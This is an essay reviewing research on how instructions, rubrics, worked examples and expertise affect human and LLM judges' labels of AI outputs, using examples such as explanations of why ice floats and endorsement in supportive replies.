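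A similar doubt applies to another of their findings. Pairs that sharply divided raters in one format mostly didn't in the other, and disagreement in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2. The researchers conclude that very few items are ambiguous in themselves. But with two raters per item, one careless answer can make an easy item look ambiguous, and that would rarely happen to the same item in both formats.

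Examples are a third thing researchers can vary. Developers often add them to instructions to make an abstract criterion clear, but raters may copy more from an example than the developer intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language benchmarks that crowdworkers had written after reading sample items. The samples often followed a recognisable pattern, which the workers reproduced. A model may then learn the pattern instead of the task, which can make it look more capable than it is.

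Those workers were writing items, not rating outputs, so the finding applies to preference labels only by analogy. But if every good answer in the guidelines is long and has headings, raters may conclude that length and headings make an answer good. Pairing a short correct answer with a long flawed one in some examples, and a long correct answer with a short flawed one in others, would make that mistake less likely.

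None of these experiments on model outputs changed only the wording of the question. Together they suggest that context and format can change labels somewhat, but they don't show how much of a problem the ambiguity of the word "better" is for a developer.

### Finding and repairing unclear instructions

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had labelled data, nine of whom had also managed labelling projects. They found that teams often treat agreement among annotators as proof of quality.

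Harvey and colleagues want teams to treat labelling as measurement. A team first defines the concept, then designs a way to measure it, applies that method to the items, and finally checks whether the results are repeatable and correct. A developer who asks raters to pick the "better" of two outputs without defining "better" has skipped the first step.

They distinguish five sources of bad labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. These can look the same in the data but need different remedies. Suppose raters disagree about which of the two answers about ice is better. If some were careless, the developer can replace or retrain them. If they read "better" differently, she has to rewrite the question, and replacing the raters would not help. If they understood the question but have different tastes, neither remedy applies. The sources can also combine.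 *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which groups the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the raters, notes that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

A pilot round is one way to tell these sources apart. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, describe one for seven labelling tasks, such as sorting billing records and judging whether an image matches a text. Ten professional annotators labelled the same 50 or so items from each task. The researchers looked for systematic disagreements, collected the annotators' questions, answered them in one document and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labelled each of the 1,500 items per task.

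Ke and colleagues say that this leaves only disagreements that reflect real difficulty, but they don't report how much annotators agreed before the revision, so their results don't establish that. After the revision, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, still ranged from 0.39 to 0.84. It was lowest for yes-or-no questions about medical privacy and highest when annotators chose among 31 billing categories. A long list of options isn't necessarily confusing if the boundaries between them are clear. Some of the remaining disagreement about privacy may be unavoidable, or the guidelines may still have a gap that nobody asked about.

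Raters can ask only about gaps they notice in the instructions, and all of OpenAI's survey respondents thought their instructions were clear. A developer should therefore also have raters explain their choices on a few items. If two raters choose different answers about ice, one because of the false remark and the other because of the style, the developer can tell from their explanations which word to define.

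### Rewriting one instruction

The instruction "Choose the better response, using your best judgment" has all the gaps described above. The table shows one way to rewrite it for the question about why ice floats.

| New instruction | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| The user is fourteen and is studying for a science test. | Missing context |
| Choose the response with fewer factual errors. | Undefined word |
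| Count every statement a science teacher would mark wrong, however small. Look up anything you are unsure of. | Unstated threshold |
| If the responses have the same number of errors, choose the one this student would understand more easily. | No order of priority |
| If you still see no difference, mark a tie. | No rule for ties |
| If a response declines to answer, mark it as a refusal and do not compare the two. | No rule for refusals |

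Under the new instruction, the single sentence is the better response because the paragraph's false remark counts as an error, however minor it seems. A rater who chooses the paragraph because he enjoyed it more can no longer believe he has followed the instruction.

A pilot would probably show that the rewritten instruction creates a new problem by favouring vague answers. "Ice floats because of its physical properties" contains no errors, so it would beat any fuller explanation with one small error. Raters who followed the instruction perfectly would all prefer this useless answer, and a language model trained on their labels would learn to say as little as possible. The developer could fix this by having raters first check whether each response gives a reason the student could use in the test, and compare errors only if both do.

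## Whether clear instructions can stand in for expertise

Telling raters to look up anything they are unsure of, as in the rewritten instruction about ice, won't help a rater who is sure the false remark is true.

If experts differ from lay raters only in understanding the task better, as Culbertson and Gross suspected of their more consistent groups, good instructions should make expert and lay labels alike. Some gap should remain even with careful instructions if experts notice things that lay raters miss. One way to find out is to give experts and lay raters the same written criteria and measure the remaining gap.

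### Spotting endorsement

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, came close to running this test on replies to people in distress. They collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to write a rubric of nine behaviours in three groups. Soothe covers comfort and reassurance. Reframe covers offering another way to understand what happened. Endorse covers agreeing with the user about other people's motives, agreeing about who is to blame, and heightening emotion. Raters decide whether each behaviour is present, then rate its strength from 1 to 4.

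Endorsement is easy to mistake for kindness. One of the rubric's examples, "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate", reports the user's view without sharing it. Another, "They clearly don't respect you", presents a guess about other people as fact. Chi and colleagues worry that replies like the second could entrench a mistaken view, though they did not measure effects on users. They accept that endorsement is sometimes right, such as when someone has treated the user unfairly.

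Two LLM judges scored the replies. The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default, but the friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version endorsed less and reframed more. The friend version stated guesses about motives or the future as facts 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version.

Two raters from a university counselling programme then applied the rubric to 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited online used a lay version on 90 replies, including those 60. About three lay people judged each reply, and the researchers took their majority verdict on whether each behaviour was present.

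The table compares the verdicts on Endorse, counting each of its three behaviours separately in each reply. The first row contains real figures. The researchers give only a percentage for the second row, so its total of 100 is invented.

| Both clinically trained raters | Lay majority: present | Lay majority: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Absent | 14 | 86 | 100 |

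Sensitivity is the share of cases where a behaviour was present that the lay majority marked as present, which was 18 out of 30 (60%). Specificity is the share of cases where a behaviour was absent that it marked as absent, which was 86 out of 100. Both figures matter, because a rater who marked every behaviour as present would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero. With only 30 cases where a behaviour was present, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 42% to 75%.

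The next table gives results for all three groups of behaviours. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) come from the formulas Huang and Ferreira applied to judgments about words, using one minus the specificity as the false alarm rate.

| Behaviour | Present cases found | Absent cases recognised | d′ | c | Kappa between clinically trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 1.31 | −0.43 | 0.80 |
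| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 1.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On these figures, lay raters could tell present from absent about equally well for all three. They missed more endorsement mainly because they were more reluctant to mark it. Instructions can change that reluctance, for example by showing a few mild cases that count. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, the lay majority would find about 75% of the endorsement and correctly mark about 75% of the absent cases as absent. It would miss less endorsement but raise more false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error, raters would have to get better at telling present from absent.

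The estimates of d′ are rough, and raters disagreed far more than the majority verdicts show. Chi and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation for ratings of each behaviour's strength. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It was 0.29 for Soothe and 0.27 for Reframe, but only 0.08 for Endorse, so a single lay rater's score for endorsement contains very little information.

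The clinically trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge, with a kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The 30 present cases are those that both of them marked, so neither could have missed one. A third clinician might have missed some, as Popov and colleagues' professional translators missed errors that other translators had marked. Without a similar comparison here, nobody can say how much of the missing 40% is due to a lack of training.

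Some of the disagreement may come from the rubric. Raters are supposed to rate a behaviour's strength only if it is present, but the published rubric describes the lowest strength of agreement about blame as "No concordance". One rater could mark agreement as absent from a neutral reply while another marks it as present at the lowest strength, and both could cite the rubric in support. A pilot round would probably catch this.

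Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, scoring the friend 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference between friend and therapist was well within the half-point margin the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. They conclude that preference-based evaluations have a blind spot. That is plausible, but they compared whole versions, each of which produced replies with and without endorsement, rather than comparing those two kinds of reply. Some raters may also have noticed the endorsement and still found the reply helpful. In that case they reported their preference correctly, and a developer who wants to know about endorsement has to ask raters about it separately.

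The two LLM judges' scores for Endorse agreed with the average of the clinically trained raters' scores at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the average lay score. The judges had the full rubric, not the lay version, and probably a good deal of psychology from their training, so the difference could be due to fuller instructions or to background knowledge. Every lay rater received the lay rubric, so the study can't show how much it helped them.

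### Criteria that experts wrote down afterwards

Instructions can pass on expertise only if experts can describe how they judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored patent-based business proposals on properties such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three were researchers in language processing and six worked in the IT industry. Lin and colleagues later asked the experts to describe their professional background, state their criteria for each property, and explain their scores for a few example proposals.

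Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. They used model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights, and varied how much information about the expert went into the edit. A score counted as correct only if it matched the expert's exactly.

Given only the expert's background, the model matched 29.4% of the scores on average. Adding the stated criteria lowered this to 26.3%, and adding both criteria and explanations lowered it to 24.3%. The criteria raised the match rate by two points for one expert, made no difference for another, and lowered it by up to 13 points for the other seven. If the criteria were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

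The researchers suggest that much of the experts' judgment is tacit, meaning they use knowledge they can't easily put into words. Devitt's touch typist has this kind of knowledge of the keyboard.

They also raise the possibility that the experts, who wrote down their criteria after scoring, described them inaccurately. Their standards may have changed by then, or they may have made up reasons that sounded sensible. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. That percentage could be three of just eight scores, so the true rate is very uncertain. But if experts repeat their own scores so rarely, even a perfect description of their standards would leave many scores unmatched.

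The method is a more serious problem. Researchers mostly use model editing to change facts that a model has stored, and a scoring standard is not much like a fact. Lin and colleagues tested one editing technique on one small model, and they did not give the model the criteria as instructions. For one expert, ordinary training on past scores matched the expert's scores 46% of the time, compared with 20% for editing with background information. That expert's scores therefore followed a pattern that a model could learn but the edit did not capture.

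Accuracy also varied between properties, from 36% for technical validity to 4% for innovativeness. The researchers think that properties such as innovativeness are harder because they depend on outside knowledge or values. But market size surely depends on outside knowledge too, and the model matched 34% of the experts' scores for it. Random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20%, so a result of 4% suggests that the model and the experts used different parts of the scale. A few example scores might correct this.

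The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experts can't explain their standards, but better evidence that a developer should compare an expert's stated criteria with the expert's own labels before giving those criteria to anyone else.

### Criteria that other judges can apply

Developers have had more success when the judge can read the experts' criteria. *K-Bench* (2026) describes HealthBench, a test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 health conversations, or about ten for each. In such tests, a language model usually decides whether each answer meets each criterion.

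LLM judges can apply expert-written criteria about as consistently as experts do. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses such criteria for professional questions, two of the three LLM judges agreed with experts at a kappa of about 0.60, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.589. But in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between judges and people was about 20 points lower when partial credit was also an option. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), LLM judges were stricter than experts about whether an answer satisfied a criterion, probably because they treated partial fulfilment differently. Both results suggest that experts who write criteria should also state how fully an answer must meet each one.

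Good agreement doesn't prove that the criteria supplied any expertise, because the judges might have done as well without them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* with 1,147 pairs of answers chosen to be hard to judge. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges without a rubric mostly did no better than chance. Specialised judges that first wrote their own rubric chose the better answer about 58% of the time, and rubrics written by people raised accuracy by about another 27 points.

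The people wrote their rubrics from the prompt alone, before seeing any answers. They included needs that the prompt didn't mention, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Models were good at checking explicit requirements but often failed to think of the unstated ones. Listing rest breaks takes thought but hardly any professional training, so the 27 points measure the value of a careful human rubric more than that of expertise. The gain was probably also larger than it would be on typical pairs, because these pairs were chosen to mislead ordinary judges. The benefit was smaller for ordinary essays in *iRULER* (2026), where a model's scores agreed with those of two writing tutors at a weighted kappa of 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one.

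Detailed guidelines are not always enough. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the full guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. With plain prompts, four leading models of the time matched 64% to 69% of the experts' labels on average. They matched more than 80% on one legal dataset but fewer than half on another. Newer models may well do better, but the results show that the value of guidelines can depend heavily on the task.

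Clearer criteria can also improve consistency without improving accuracy, because someone who can reword a vague rule doesn't necessarily know which reading of it is right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without any human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check. Two sets of human labels then agreed on 90.4% of the rest, with a kappa of 0.808, but experts may be most useful on the kind of subjective criteria that it removed.

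### What a checklist leaves out

Even experts may judge less well when they have to use a checklist. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. For each task, they used prompts designed to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce three versions of different quality. Practising lawyers scored some of the work against detailed rubrics that legal experts had written for each task. In other cases, they chose the better of two versions.

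The lawyers' choices matched the intended order far better than their rubric scores did. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half the time. The difference was smaller on a measure based on individual judgments, where choices scored 66.9% and rubric scores 54.2%.

One explanation is that the lawyers recognised qualities, such as persuasive force, that the rubrics did not list. If so, even lay raters who followed the rubrics perfectly would miss them. But LLM judges also recovered the order better by comparing versions, so the explanation may not be specific to lawyers. The rubrics may have listed points that all three versions covered, or the prompts may have changed the polish of the work more than its legal substance. The "correct" order came from the prompts, although a lawyer with over 30 years' experience had confirmed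 that the differences in quality were realistic.

### Three hours on difficult cases

How researchers ask experts for their knowledge may matter as much as whether the experts can write it down. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two education experts who were labelling what tutors do in maths lessons. The experts spent six months labelling transcripts together and improving their codebook, a list of 29 labels with definitions, examples and rules for using them.

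The researchers then looked for quicker ways to improve the first version of the codebook. Six language models from different companies used that version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers took strong disagreement between the models as a sign that the codebook was unclear or lacked a rule. The experts then edited a language model's proposed revisions, answered its questions about the unclear rules, or labelled contested remarks themselves and explained each choice. After the second and third tasks, a language model used their answers to rewrite the codebook.

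To test each codebook, the same six models used it to label 4,032 other remarks, on which the experts had already agreed.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Matched experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained cases | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
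| Experts' own final version | Six months of work | 57.8% |

Each expert labelled and explained just 60 remarks, and the resulting codebook beat the first version by 11.5 points and the experts' own final version by 7.1. The gain was largest for the ten labels on which the models had disagreed most. Their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.295 to 0.568.

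The revision without experts brought no improvement, much like the clarified rubrics in *Agreement Without Alignment*. Models could find the unclear cases, but someone who understood tutoring had to settle them. Asking the experts about cases may also have brought out knowledge they had not thought to write as rules, as it did with the neonatal nurses Kahneman and Klein describe.

The three hours weren't a substitute for the six months, because the experts had finished the project before they tried the quicker methods, and their explanations drew on what they had learned from it. They also labelled the contested cases last, after practising on the other two tasks, and their labels could change 24 entries in the codebook, while most versions of the other methods changed only 12. The study by He and colleagues covered only two experts on one project.

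Explanations helped here, although they had lowered accuracy in the experiment with business proposals. The education experts explained fresh decisions on hard cases, after months of agreeing on what the labels meant, and large models were given the results as instructions. Lin and colleagues asked for explanations after the original scoring and edited them into a small model. Given these differences, their poor results more likely came from the method than from a general inability of experts to explain themselves. But even with the best codebook, the models failed to match 35% of the labels. Some of these mismatches may be due to tacit knowledge, and others to mistakes by the models or doubtful labels in the test set.

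### Which gaps instructions can close

Instructions work best when raters have misread the task. Detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The lay raters who were reluctant to mark endorsement could probably correct much of that if shown what counts. A definition alone may not be enough, since Culbertson and Gross's least consistent subjects had one and apparently didn't apply it. Worked examples and some practice are a sensible addition.

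Instructions can also supply a missing fact if the person writing them knows which fact will matter. If a physicist adds the line "Most liquids shrink when they freeze", almost any lay rater can catch the false remark about ice. If she writes her criteria from the question alone, as *RubricBench* did for its rubrics, she will probably mention density and the open lattice of ice, but she has little reason to expect an answer to bring up other liquids. A lay rater would then confirm that the answer covers both points and still miss the error. She could prevent this by reading a few answers first, but she might then fit her criteria to the answer she happened to like.

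This arrangement still requires an expert, but she writes criteria instead of labelling. This saves her time if lay raters or LLM judges will compare hundreds of answers to the same question. If every prompt is new, writing ten criteria per conversation may take her longer than choosing the better answer herself. The evidence for the arrangement comes mostly from LLM judges, whose training data may already have included many of the facts in question. None of these studies measured how many more errors lay people catch when they have an expert's list of facts.

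The hardest gap to close is a lack of training in spotting problems. A rater may understand the question and have all the facts they need, yet miss that a warm reply presents a guess about someone's motives as true. With the lay version of the rubric, 40% of such cases went unmarked, and on the estimate above, about a quarter would still go unmarked with a neutral threshold. Difficult cases with an expert's reasons seem the most promising kind of instruction for this gap, but He and colleagues tested them only on language models. Researchers could test them on people by showing some lay raters 20 replies with clinicians' labels and reasons before they start. A rise in d′, not just a lower threshold, would show that these raters had learned to notice some of what the clinicians notice.
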